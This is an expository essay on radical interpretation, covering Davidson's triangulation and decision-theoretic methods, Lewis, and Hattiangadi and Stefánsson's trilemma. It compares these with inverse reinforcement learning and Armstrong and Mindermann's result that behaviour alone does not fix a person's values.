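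There are also many ways to classify any one of these causes. Hilary Putnam argued that someone who learns "water" from samples of H₂O has a word for that substance alone, even if he knows no chemistry, so the word would not apply to a different liquid that looked and tasted the same. Davidson saw no reason why chemical structure should be the similarity that counts. Two people drinking from a stream are responding to the same thing whether we classify it as H₂O or as a clear liquid that quenches thirst, so finding the shared cause of their responses does not settle which classification their word follows.

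Davidson's answer was that people are built to find certain things similar. We group cows together, and we also group together the sounds someone makes near them. Ludwig objects that Davidson could not allow this answer, because it uses a fact about our psychology that we know from our own case. The answer also assumes that the speaker groups things as we do. That is a safe assumption about other human beings, but a creature that could sense magnetic fields might group things differently.

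Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks what a second individual adds if one alone cannot have thoughts with definite contents. Verheggen replies that he is looking at the pair from outside, as an observer trying to infer their thoughts from their behaviour. On her account, no such observer could succeed without joining the conversation, because the speakers themselves help to fix which causes matter. She accepts that this explains meaning by appeal to people who already mean things, and that it gives only a necessary condition. This seems a large concession, because it leaves Davidson with a claim about what speakers must have done, but the fact that two speakers respond to a common cause no longer explains how they picked out that cause.

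Sumpter's statistical version of triangulation has the same difficulty. If a team misses its first two shots, an estimate based on those shots alone gives it no chance of scoring. Statisticians avoid this by starting from the record of related cases, which Sumpter describes as triangulation turned into a procedure. Suppose an analyst treats the related cases as equal to 20 earlier shots with 2 goals. After the two misses, her estimate is 2/22, or about 9%. If she had used 20 penalty kicks with 15 goals, it would be 15/22, or about 68%. Someone therefore has to decide which cases are related before the shared record can help.

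An interpreter can often separate causes that usually occur together. She can show the two viewers an old recording, which keeps the picture but removes the current event. If they learn the date and take back what they said, they were probably talking about the event, not the picture. She can't use such a test to separate cows from the ancestry of cows, because she will never find one without the other. She has to assume that the speaker picks out the things she would, or follow Lewis in holding that some properties are more natural than others and so easier to mean.

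### How children and machines learn words

Children use other people's attention to work out what words refer to well before they can discuss what a word means. Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' Ability to Consult the Speaker for Clues to Word Reference*, had an experimenter name a new toy while the infant was looking at a different one. By about eighteen months, infants tended to connect the word with the toy the speaker was looking at. A learner who paired each word with whatever they were looking at themselves would have chosen the wrong toy.

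Infants can also learn words by comparing scenes. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants Rapidly Learn Word-Referent Mappings via Cross-Situational Statistics*, showed infants of 12 and 14 months two objects at a time while playing two made-up words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. There were six words and six objects, and the session lasted less than four minutes. Afterwards the infants looked longer at the right object when they heard its name.

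Comparing the scenes in which a word is used can quickly narrow down what it names. Suppose a scene contains 20 things that a new word might name, and each of the 19 wrong ones has an even chance of being present on any later occasion when someone uses the word. After five more occasions, the expected number of wrong candidates that have been present every time is 19/32, or about 0.6. After ten, it is about 0.02. But comparing scenes never eliminates the undetached parts of the object, because they are present whenever the object is.

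In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of learning on a neural network. They trained it on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and on transcripts of what people said to him. The network learned to match words with images from the same moments. In a test on 22 words, it chose the right picture out of four 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that the words no longer went with their scenes, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

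So a learner can connect many nouns with the right pictures without anyone responding to it. This counts against the idea that learning words always takes live interaction, though the adults in the video had already made the task easier by talking to the child about what was in front of him. The test also shows little about how broadly the network applies each word. A network that connected "ball" with anything round would do well as long as the other three pictures showed nothing round.

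### Words for things that are not in view

Davidson did not think people triangulate on every word. A child can learn "llama" by hearing that a llama is a woolly animal related to the camel. Verheggen explains that the speaker's history only has to lead back, perhaps indirectly, to words he learned in shared situations. The longer that route is, the less those situations determine what his words mean.

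Shared surroundings can help an interpreter work out words for small numbers. She can find out that a man uses one word for groups of three goats, three huts and three people. But they are both responding to the goats, huts or people, since the number three does not cause anything. For a number like 7,482, they may never have shared a scene with that many things in it, so she has to rely on how he counts and how he builds long number words from short ones.

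If the speaker accepts a sentence about yesterday's rain, the interpreter can compare it with her own notes. A flood that happened before either of them was born may still be a cause of what he says, but so are the stories he has heard about it, and she can't take him to see the flood the way she can take him out into fog.

Triangulation helps least to fix what theoretical words such as "gravity" are about, because two people can watch the same stone fall and agree that it fell while explaining it differently. Quine's two linguists, with their theories A and B, disagreed about exactly this part of a speaker's language.

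## Adding the speaker's choices to what she says

An interpreter can learn something about a theoretical word like "gravity" from what a speaker treats as evidence, even though two people cannot settle what the word means by watching the same stone fall. Suppose she has tentatively read one of a man's sentences as "There is a patter on the roof" and another as "It is raining". If she is right, he should become more confident that it is raining when he accepts the sentence about the patter. A list of the sentences he holds true cannot show this, because it does not record how confident he is. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, traces Davidson's attempts, from 1978 onwards, to use a speaker's preferences to work out how strongly the speaker believes each sentence.

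### Belief and desire from preferences

A man who pays a dollar for a raffle ticket may think he is likely to win, or he may think he has little chance but badly want the prize. His choice depends on what he believes and what he wants, just as whether he accepts a sentence depends on what he believes and what the sentence means. Decision theorists represent the belief by a probability and the desire by a number called a utility. They assume that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

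A *representation theorem* is a proof that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, some set of probabilities and utilities yields exactly those preferences. A typical condition is that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Some of these theorems also prove that only one set of probabilities fits the preferences.

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey found a way to separate what a person believes from what he wants. Suppose a man would rather have a horse than a cow. We offer him a choice between "a horse if the coin lands heads, a cow if it lands tails" and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. If he has no preference between the gambles, he must think heads and tails equally likely, as long as he does not care how the coin lands for its own sake.

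We can now use the coin to measure his desires. Let the cow have utility 0 and the horse utility 1. If he is indifferent between a boat and a coin gamble for the horse or the cow, the boat has utility 0.5. If he is indifferent between a goat and a coin gamble for the boat or the cow, the goat has utility 0.25. If he is also indifferent between the goat and "a horse if it rains tomorrow, otherwise a cow", he gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.25.

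Davidson admired this method but could not use it. As he explains in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a posthumous collection of his essays, we have to describe the gambles to the man, and a radical interpreter does not yet speak his language. She could not tell that he took a sentence to offer a gamble until she had already interpreted much of what he says.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, published in 1965, does not use gambles of this kind. In it, people have preferences about which propositions are true, and the value of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a man thinks there is a one in four chance that the next card is a club, and he can make a bet that wins him four dollars if it is and loses him one dollar if it is not. The proposition that he bets is then worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1, or 25 cents, to him.

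A tautology, such as "Either he bets or he does not", is true whatever happens, so Jeffrey gives it a value of 0. Its value must also be the average of the values of betting and not betting. This gives a formula for the probability of any sentence *s* that the man is not indifferent about:

prob(*s*) = −des(not *s*) ÷ (des(*s*) − des(not *s*))

Here "des" stands for desirability, Jeffrey's word for utility. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory.

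### Davidson's unified theory

Jeffrey's propositions are already meaningful, so an interpreter cannot begin with them either. Davidson replaced them with the speaker's own uninterpreted sentences. His interpreter starts from evidence that the speaker would rather have one sentence true than another. The interpreter can have this evidence without knowing what either sentence means.

Davidson did not explain how the interpreter would get this evidence. He thought she could try out a way of detecting these preferences, and if it was wrong, she would find out because the theory would give unintelligible results. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, find the procedure puzzling, since a speaker who picks one sentence over another might do so because he believes it or because he wants it to be true.

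The next step is to find the logical words, because Jeffrey's formulas depend on words such as "not" and "or". Davidson looked for a single connective meaning "not both", which logicians write as "|". Every other connective that depends only on truth and falsity can be built from it. For example, "*s* | *s*" means "not both *s* and *s*", which is equivalent to "not *s*". And "*t* | (*t* | *t*)" means "not both *t* and not *t*", which is always true.

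A tautology's value lies between the values of *s* and not *s*, so a speaker cannot rank both of them above a tautology or both below it. If "|" means "not both", then "*s* | *s*" means not *s*, and "*t* | (*t* | *t*)" is a tautology. The speaker should therefore never rank "*s*" and "*s* | *s*" both above "*t* | (*t* | *t*)" or both below it. The interpreter can check this for every sentence she has, without understanding any of them. Davidson added that "*s* | *s*" must not have the same value for every *s*, which excludes, for instance, a connective that always produces a truth.

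He had tried other connectives first. In 1979 he proposed to recognise "either … or …, but not both" by the rule that such a compound never ranks above both of its parts or below both. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that this rule fails. Rabinowicz gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, C, D and E, worth 0, 2 and 3. "C or D" is worth 1 and "C or E" is worth 1.5. The compound "either C or D, or C or E, but not both" is true exactly when D or E happens, so it is worth 2.5, more than either of its parts.

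The "not both" test has gaps too. Rabinowicz points out that a connective meaning "neither … nor" passes it, because "*t* | (*t* | *t*)" would then be a contradiction. Jeffrey's theory gives contradictions no value, so the man would have no preferences that count against reading the connective as "not both". An extra condition removes this case, but "it is impossible that both" might still pass. Rabinowicz suggests that the interpreter adopt "not both" as a hypothesis and see whether the man's other preferences then make sense. This reply seems fair and fits Davidson's view that the interpreter tests her theory as a whole.

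Once she has identified the logical words, she can compare how probable the man thinks different sentences are. Suppose he would be equally pleased to learn that his sister is visiting and that he has won a prize. If he expected the visit but had little hope of the prize, he will be much more upset to learn that his sister is not coming than that he has not won. So when two sentences are equally welcome to him, he thinks the one whose negation would upset him more is more probable.

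She starts on the meanings of whole sentences only after that. She notes which events make the man more confident that "glip" is true, and if rain does, she tentatively reads "glip" as "it is raining". Davidson relied on charity here, as in his earlier procedure. She interprets more theoretical words by finding out which sentences raise the probability of others. Davidson wanted to show that someone could in principle work out beliefs, desires and meanings together without knowing any of them first. He did not mean the procedure as a description of how people come to understand one another.

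There is a mathematical difficulty even in principle. Bolker's theorem applies to a collection of propositions in which every consistent proposition has a stronger consistent one, and every set, even an infinite one, has a conjunction. Rabinowicz shows that such a collection must have more members than any language has sentences. An approximate version of the theorem might be enough for an interpreter, but Davidson did not offer one.

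### Why the answer is not unique

Jeffrey's theory has another limitation, which Davidson knew about and accepted. Suppose a man will gain something if a coin toss comes up heads and lose something if it comes up tails. The table gives three accounts of his beliefs and desires.

| Account | Probability of heads | Utility of heads | Probability of tails | Utility of tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
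| Heads likelier | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Tails likelier | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | −2/3 |

On each account he prefers heads to a tautology and a tautology to tails, and the probability-weighted average utility of the two outcomes is 0. Probability times utility is always 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. His preferences determine these products but not the individual probabilities and utilities.

With only two outcomes, it is hardly surprising that different numbers fit. But the same thing happens however many sentences the man ranks. If probabilities P and utilities U fit his preferences, so do

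U′ = (aU + b) ÷ (cU + d)

P′ = P × (cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions: ad − bc is greater than 0, cU + d is positive for every sentence, and cU + d equals 1 for a tautology. The second account in the table comes from setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. For heads, cU + d is then 1.5, so the probability becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the utility 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3. For tails it is 0.5, which gives 0.25 and −2. Setting c = −1/2 gives the third account.

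The rule works because U′ always rises when U does, so the ranking of sentences stays the same. The rule also gives the right averages. When two sentences cannot both be true, the value of P for "one or the other" is the sum of its values for the two sentences, and the same holds for P × U. P′ and P′ × U′ also add up this way, because each is made by multiplying P and P × U by fixed numbers and adding the results.

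The freedom this leaves depends on what else the man cares about. If heads and tails are the best and worst things he considers, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and the probability of heads can be anything between 0 and 1. If he also considers outcomes worth 10 and −10, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of heads between 0.45 and 0.55. His preferences would fix the probability at exactly 0.5 only if his utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unlimited, and it would be odd if a person needed unlimited desires to have definite beliefs.

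Ramsey could have settled the matter by swapping the heads prize with the tails prize and seeing whether the man minded. Davidson gave up that test when he stopped using gambles. He thought the loss of precision was appropriate, because an interpreter can offset a change in probabilities by changing the utilities, just as she can offset a change in meanings by changing beliefs. He also compares the freedom left in choosing meanings to the choice between grams and ounces. That comparison doesn't fit the coin, as his comparison with temperature scales didn't fit "glip", because the three accounts disagree about whether the man thinks heads is more likely than tails.

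It can also affect what his words mean. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that Davidson's interpreter has to know which sentences a man holds true before she can choose meanings that make most of them true. If she counts a sentence as held true when its probability is above 0.6, he holds the sentence for heads true on the second account, the one for tails on the third, and neither on the first. So the set of sentences she should try to make true, under the principle of charity, is different on each account.

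She might avoid this problem by comparing complete interpretations instead of settling the probabilities first. If the man has watched the coin land heads about half the time, she can reject an account on which he gives heads a probability of 0.75, because it makes him look unreasonable. She would then be relying on an assumption about what a sensible person believes, not on his preferences. Watching him learn would not remove the need for this assumption, because if he revises his probabilities in the standard way when he gets new evidence, all three accounts predict the same new preferences.

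### Taking an umbrella

The man in the rain example might mean "it is dry" by "glip" and be wrong about the weather nine days out of ten. Davidson's test for "not both" does not exclude this reading, because the reading does not change what the logical words mean. The probabilities and desirabilities of the man's sentences do not exclude it either, since they would be the same whatever "glip" was about.

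Suppose he also takes an umbrella on days when he says "glip" and leaves it at home on other days. Like covering his grain, this is evidence that "glip" means "rain" only if he wants what people ordinarily want, in this case to stay dry. He might instead want the umbrella for shade and enjoy getting wet when it rains. The table shows how the two explanations could fit his behaviour equally well. Its values compare having the umbrella with not having it.

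| | "Glip" means rain | "Glip" means dry |
|---|---|---|
| His probability of rain on "glip" days | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| His probability of rain on other days | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value of the umbrella if it rains | 3 | −1 |
| Value of the umbrella if it is dry | −1 | 3 |
| Expected value of taking it on "glip" days | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Expected value of taking it on other days | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Seeing the man take his umbrella can still help an interpreter who has some idea of what people want. After a long record of his words and the weather, the odds in favour of "rain" were 19 to 1. Suppose she also thinks there is a 0.95 chance that he has the ordinary desires in the table and a 0.05 chance that he has the reversed ones, whatever his words mean and however reliable he is. After she has seen him say "glip" and take the umbrella day after day, the odds rise to 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, because on the reversed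 reading he must now have unusual desires as well as unusual beliefs. If she had thought the two sets of desires equally likely, the odds would have stayed at 19 to 1.

More kinds of behaviour can help. He might also cover his grain and bring in his washing. If explaining each choice on the reversed reading requires its own equally unlikely desire, the odds become 19⁴ to 1, or about 130,000 to 1. If one desire could explain all three choices, such as a general liking for wet things, the grain and the washing would add very little. Observing choices is valuable mainly because it is hard to find a simple set of strange desires that explains everything someone does.

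### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

A defender of Davidson or Lewis might hope to avoid assumptions about what people are like by finding a theorem that derives a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences alone. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can do this, because each one either leaves several interpretations open, sets conditions that real people do not meet, or requires information the interpreter cannot have.

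Jeffrey's theory allows several interpretations that fit the same preferences. In one example, Karla considers two sentences. One is that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same but with Copenhagen in place of London. She may well think the Copenhagen sentence more likely. But because she very much wants a successful career, an interpreter can find probabilities that fit all her preferences and make the London sentence more likely.

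Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does yield a single set of probabilities, but it requires much stronger conditions. Karla would need preferences about every way of matching outcomes to possible states of the world, including acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later showed that two such acts are enough. Even so, if Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she must have a preference about an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No one could perform such an act, and she may have no view about it.

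Jeffrey's own conditions may also be too strong for real people. He requires that when two sentences cannot both be true, "one or the other" must rank between them. Rabinowicz describes someone who prefers a million dollars for certain to a 90% chance of five million. An even chance of getting either the million or the 90% chance carries a 5% risk of ending up with nothing, and someone who has to accept some risk anyway may prefer the plain 90% chance of the larger prize. The even chance then ranks below both options instead of between them. If they understood the bet, the students who bet on the longer sequence of die rolls, which could not come up without the shorter one, also had preferences that no set of probabilities can explain.

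Other decision theorists have added information to Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce added facts about which of two things a person is more confident of, but those are part of what a radical interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley added preferences about conditionals. For example, a person might prefer learning "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if dinner is beef, there will be beer". We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice we could offer would reveal her preference between the two conditionals. Davidson's interpreter could try asking her about the sentences themselves, but would first have to find her word for "if". His method finds only words whose effect depends on truth and falsity alone, and Bradley's "if" is not one of them.

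Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a definite fact about what Karla believes. Davidson did not always agree, so he could accept that several interpretations remain and deny that this is a problem. Their argument still shows that his theory leaves much more open than he suggested. They do not claim to have ruled out every decision theory, but they think that conditions weak enough for everyone with beliefs to meet are unlikely to be strong enough to determine what those beliefs are.

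### The man in a bubble

A different problem would remain even if the probabilities of nearby events were fixed. In *Representational Scepticism* (2016), Williams describes "bubble" interpretations, on which a person thinks events beyond his immediate surroundings are very unlikely and does not care about them anyway. Suppose a man posts a letter to his brother in another town. We would normally say he wants his brother to read it and thinks there is a 90% chance that he will. If his brother's reading it is worth 10 to him, posting it has an expected value of 9. On a bubble interpretation, he doubts that there is another town at all and values putting the letter in the box for its own sake, at 9, so both interpretations predict that he will post it.

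A person always acts where he is, so an interpreter can also give each action a purpose in that place. If the man later walks to the station to meet his brother, she can suppose that he wants to be at the station. Watching him longer will not refute this, but she will have to credit him with a long list of odd local desires. She can reject the bubble if she assumes that people usually want things for intelligible reasons and base their beliefs about distant places on evidence such as letters and maps.

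### What Lewis needed from decision theory

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson direct their argument at Lewis as well as Davidson. They think Lewis needed a representation theorem because an interpreter cannot start from his principle of Charity. To apply it to Karla, the interpreter would already have to know what Karla's evidence was and what Karla believed before she had it. Elliott replies that Lewis never tried to derive beliefs and desires from preferences alone. On his reading, Lewis wanted the account of a person's evidence, beliefs, desires and actions that works best as a whole, so the interpreter does not have to establish any one of them first.

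Elliott also distinguishes the conditions of a theory from those of a theorem. A person's preferences can fit Jeffrey's theory perfectly without covering the enormous set of propositions that Bolker used in his proof. Lewis needed even less, because he expected people to be only roughly rational. The fact that nobody meets the conditions of Bolker's or Savage's theorem is therefore no objection to him.

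Elliott adds that choices do not reveal preferences as simply as some decision theorists have supposed. For example, Karl is cycling along a path and meets another cyclist on the wrong side. He would most like to change lanes, but if he can't, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. We might try to confirm this by watching what he does when he cannot change lanes. But he would first have to learn that he cannot, and he might then conclude that the other cyclist cannot either, and stop. His choice would show what he prefers after learning this, not what he preferred before. The same problem could affect Davidson's interpreter, since offering a speaker a choice between two sentences may change what she believes about them.

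Elliott seems right about what Lewis was trying to do. His reply removes the objection that real people do not qualify, but it does not make the answer unique. Lewis would reject the bubble interpretation because it makes no sense for a man to care only about putting letters in boxes. That is a judgment about what people are like, and no one could derive it from the man's choices.

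## The same difficulty in inferring values from behaviour

Researchers who want AI systems to act on people's values face a problem much like the interpreter's. People find it hard to write down everything they want, so one proposal, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, is for a system to work it out from what they do. The usual methods treat people as rational, apart perhaps from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, as the students did with the four cards, so the system has to work out what someone wants and, at the same time, how they go wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the two cannot be separated using behaviour alone. They also argued that preferring simple explanations would not help.

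### Any values fit any behaviour

Their proof needs four definitions. A person faces various situations, called states, and has a set of possible actions.

- A *policy* gives the action he takes in each state.
- A *reward function* gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, according to how much he values it.
- A *planner* is the rule that turns his reward function into a policy, biases included.
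- A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are *compatible* with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, which means that the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never arise, so she would learn nothing by watching him longer.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner is compatible with both. The proof is that a planner that produces π from every reward function also produces it from *R*. A man who gardens every evening might therefore love gardening, hate it, or care only about stamps.

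The proof is almost trivial, but the result is a problem for a system that tries to help the man. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the most reward any policy could earn and the reward it earns. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Reversing a reward function shows why. Suppose the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10, and no other reward function has a wider gap. If the system's policy earns 4, its regret is 6. If the man's real rewards are the opposite, the same policy earns −4 when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so one of them must be at least 10, and the system can't rule out either because the man's behaviour fits both reward functions.

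### Three degenerate pairs

Suppose a man takes his umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that would fit this or any other policy.

- The *indifferent planner* produces his policy from any reward function, and his reward function is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy planner* picks the action with the highest immediate reward. His reward is 1 for doing whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else.
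- The *reversed planner* picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and his reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's.

| Weather | Action | Reward with the greedy planner | Reward with the reversed planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Take the umbrella | 1 | −1 |
| Rain | Leave it | 0 | 0 |
| Dry | Take the umbrella | 0 | 0 |
| Dry | Leave it | 1 | −1 |

In the rain, the reversed planner compares −1 with 0 and takes the umbrella, because −1 is lower. In dry weather it leaves the umbrella for the same reason, so it acts as the man does in both cases.

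A system that accepted the first pair would conclude that he wants nothing. Under the second pair, he never makes a mistake, so if he forgets his umbrella whenever he is in a hurry, he must want to forget it. A system that accepted the third pair would try to help him by taking his umbrella away in the rain.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding one short instruction to a program for any compatible pair, to apply the planner to the reward function, produces the man's policy. A few more lines turn that policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the shortest program for any compatible pair is 1,000,000 bits long and the added code is 500 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most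 1,000,500 bits, so it is among the simplest compatible pairs.

Reversing both parts of a pair lengthens the description even less. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with each reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the reversed pair gives the same policy. A sensible account of what the man wants therefore always has a rival in which he wants the opposite, and the rival is longer by little more than two minus signs.

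Armstrong and Mindermann think that the sensible account is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every state. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to include such details. But a long account might still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, especially if people really have wants and plan how to satisfy them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument only as a conjecture.

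The small differences in length may also matter more than they seem to. The standard way of turning program lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1. But which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language. The ordinary pair is shorter in a language with a built-in instruction for maximizing, and the reversed pair may be shorter in one with an instruction for minimizing. Minimizing a loss is as common a task in engineering as maximizing a reward, and we can't work out which language to use from anything about the man.

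Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is just "0" and all the others are extremely long. Switching between two languages changes the length of each program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed account of what makes a language reasonable. Lewis faced a similar question about which properties are natural.

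Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it could still allow a new pair that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

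Chomsky's objection to Quine also applies here. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe by a law that exactly this history happens, and nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. However, that law doesn't predict the results of experiments nobody has done, while a degenerate pair correctly predicts what the man would do in every state and goes wrong only when someone uses it to decide what would be good for him.

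### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. She cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and where he is going wrong, so they must share many of them.

People don't all interpret behaviour in the same way. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Similarly, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would probably interpret the same speaker in three different ways.

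Looking inside the person's head might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he will probably beat her. Her rewards in the second case are the exact negative of those in the first, and she is rational in both.

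If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. That would suggest she wants money. But we would first have to know that a certain quantity in her brain stands for her chance of winning, and working out what brain states stand for is itself a kind of radical interpretation. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but we would need normative assumptions to interpret that too. So Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that behaviour underdetermines what people want, but not that there is no fact about what they want.

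### How far the two problems match

| Interpreting speech | Inferring values |
|---|---|
| Which sentences a speaker accepts in each situation | Which action a person takes in each state |
| His beliefs | His reward function |
| The meaning rule, which links his beliefs to the sentences he accepts | The planner, which links his reward function to his actions |
| The principle of charity | The assumption that he is mostly rational |

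The reversed pair is like the reversed reading in the rain example, which gives the man the opposite belief every day and "glip" the opposite meaning. In both cases, the two reversals cancel out.

The last row of the table is a looser match. The interpreter works out the meaning rule by assuming charity about the man's beliefs, and the observer works out the rewards by assuming that the planner is rational. Assuming rationality excludes the reversed planner but not the greedy one, on which the man is perfectly rational because he wants to do exactly what he does. The observer therefore also needs an assumption about rewards, such as Lewis's assumption that people don't have basic cravings for saucers of mud.

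A more important difference is that the interpreter can compare beliefs with the world. She can see that the reversed reading of "glip" makes the man wrong about the weather on most days. No fact about the weather can show that a man is wrong to want to get wet. The observer can compare his wants with other people's, but someone had to infer those from behaviour too. The interpreter still needs charity to count such errors against a reading, but charity gives her a definite standard for beliefs, and there is no such standard for what people should want.

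Language also has a structure that Armstrong and Mindermann's reward functions lack, because the same words appear in many sentences. In their framework, the reward for an action in one state can be unrelated to the reward for the same action in another. Real human values are probably more orderly, and a system could assume so, but that would be another normative assumption.

Once the man and the interpreter share enough language, he can correct her if she misunderstands "glip", and he can also tell her that he wants to stay dry. But speaking is a kind of action, so a complete policy already includes everything he would say about his wants, and the degenerate pairs fit those statements too. His remarks help only if she assumes that he knows what he wants and usually says so. Quine's linguist had the same trouble when she tried to settle by asking what "gavagai" meant. People may also be less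 reliable about their values than about their words, since changing the order of survey questions can change what they say they value.

### If the planner is known

Even an observer who knows the planner cannot always work out the rewards. A common model in economics and machine learning assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one. If only the immediate reward matters, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we can always fit this model to behaviour by making each action's reward the logarithm of its probability. If a man takes his umbrella on 80% of rainy days, taking it has a reward of log 0.8, about −0.22, and leaving it has a reward of log 0.2, about −1.61. The model then predicts that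 he takes it 80% of the time, but, like the greedy pair, this account only restates what he does.

Rewards can also differ without affecting behaviour if the differences cancel out over time. Suppose a man values a reward one step later at 0.9 of the same reward now. We can add 4.5 points to his reward for turning left into a park and subtract 5 when he leaves it on the next step. When he turns left, the later loss is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the change makes no difference to what he does. But if the council moves the path so that turning left leads to the station, the later loss no longer follows, and a system that had credited him with the extra 4.5 points might wrongly expect him to keep turning left.

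More observation can solve this problem if the observer knows the person's planner. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that, given this knowledge, watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant. Without it, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains however many environments the observer sees.

Economists usually add *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the real probabilities. This is close to the principle of charity. They can also hold the rewards fixed and infer the beliefs. In one study of professional tennis players, the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and used the directions of his serves to infer how he thought each direction affected his chances. As with Davidson's method, the results are only as reliable as the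 assumption. If a server avoided some directions to protect a sore shoulder, the researchers would wrongly infer that he thought those serves hurt his chances of winning.

### Learning how people go wrong

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrongly assuming people are rational can give a worse estimate of their rewards than ignoring their behaviour altogether. They also found that irrational behaviour can provide extra information if the observer models it correctly. For example, if people make more mistakes when little is at stake, their mistakes help to show how much they care about the outcome.

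No model of human behaviour will be entirely accurate, so in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how inaccurate a model can be before it leads to false conclusions about rewards. For each of the standard models, they worked out exactly which departures from it are harmless. Researchers can use these results to see how accurate a model has to be, but they still need to know something about how people really behave to tell whether theirs is accurate enough.

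One way to find out is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people with various biases. Learning the planner generally worked better than assuming that people are optimal or make only random mistakes. In some cases where the simulated people made no random mistakes, assuming that they were optimal worked better, perhaps because people who eventually reach the best place show where it is even if they take a poor route. A system can learn a planner from tasks where it already knows the rewards, or start from a nearly rational planner and adjust it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these methods because both require an assumption from outside the data.

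More recent methods make similar assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for estimating a language model's preferences and decision-making flaws together from its choices in a repeated game. The method starts with probabilities for both, so when two explanations fit the choices equally well, which one it favours depends only on those starting probabilities. *More Than Irrational* (2025) presents a method for inferring biases caused by imperfect memory, and assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They prove that an observer can infer such a person's rewards in some settings and that no method can guarantee this in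 others. They assume that the person's behaviour improves over time, which is reasonable for a beginner at chess but not for someone with a lasting bias.

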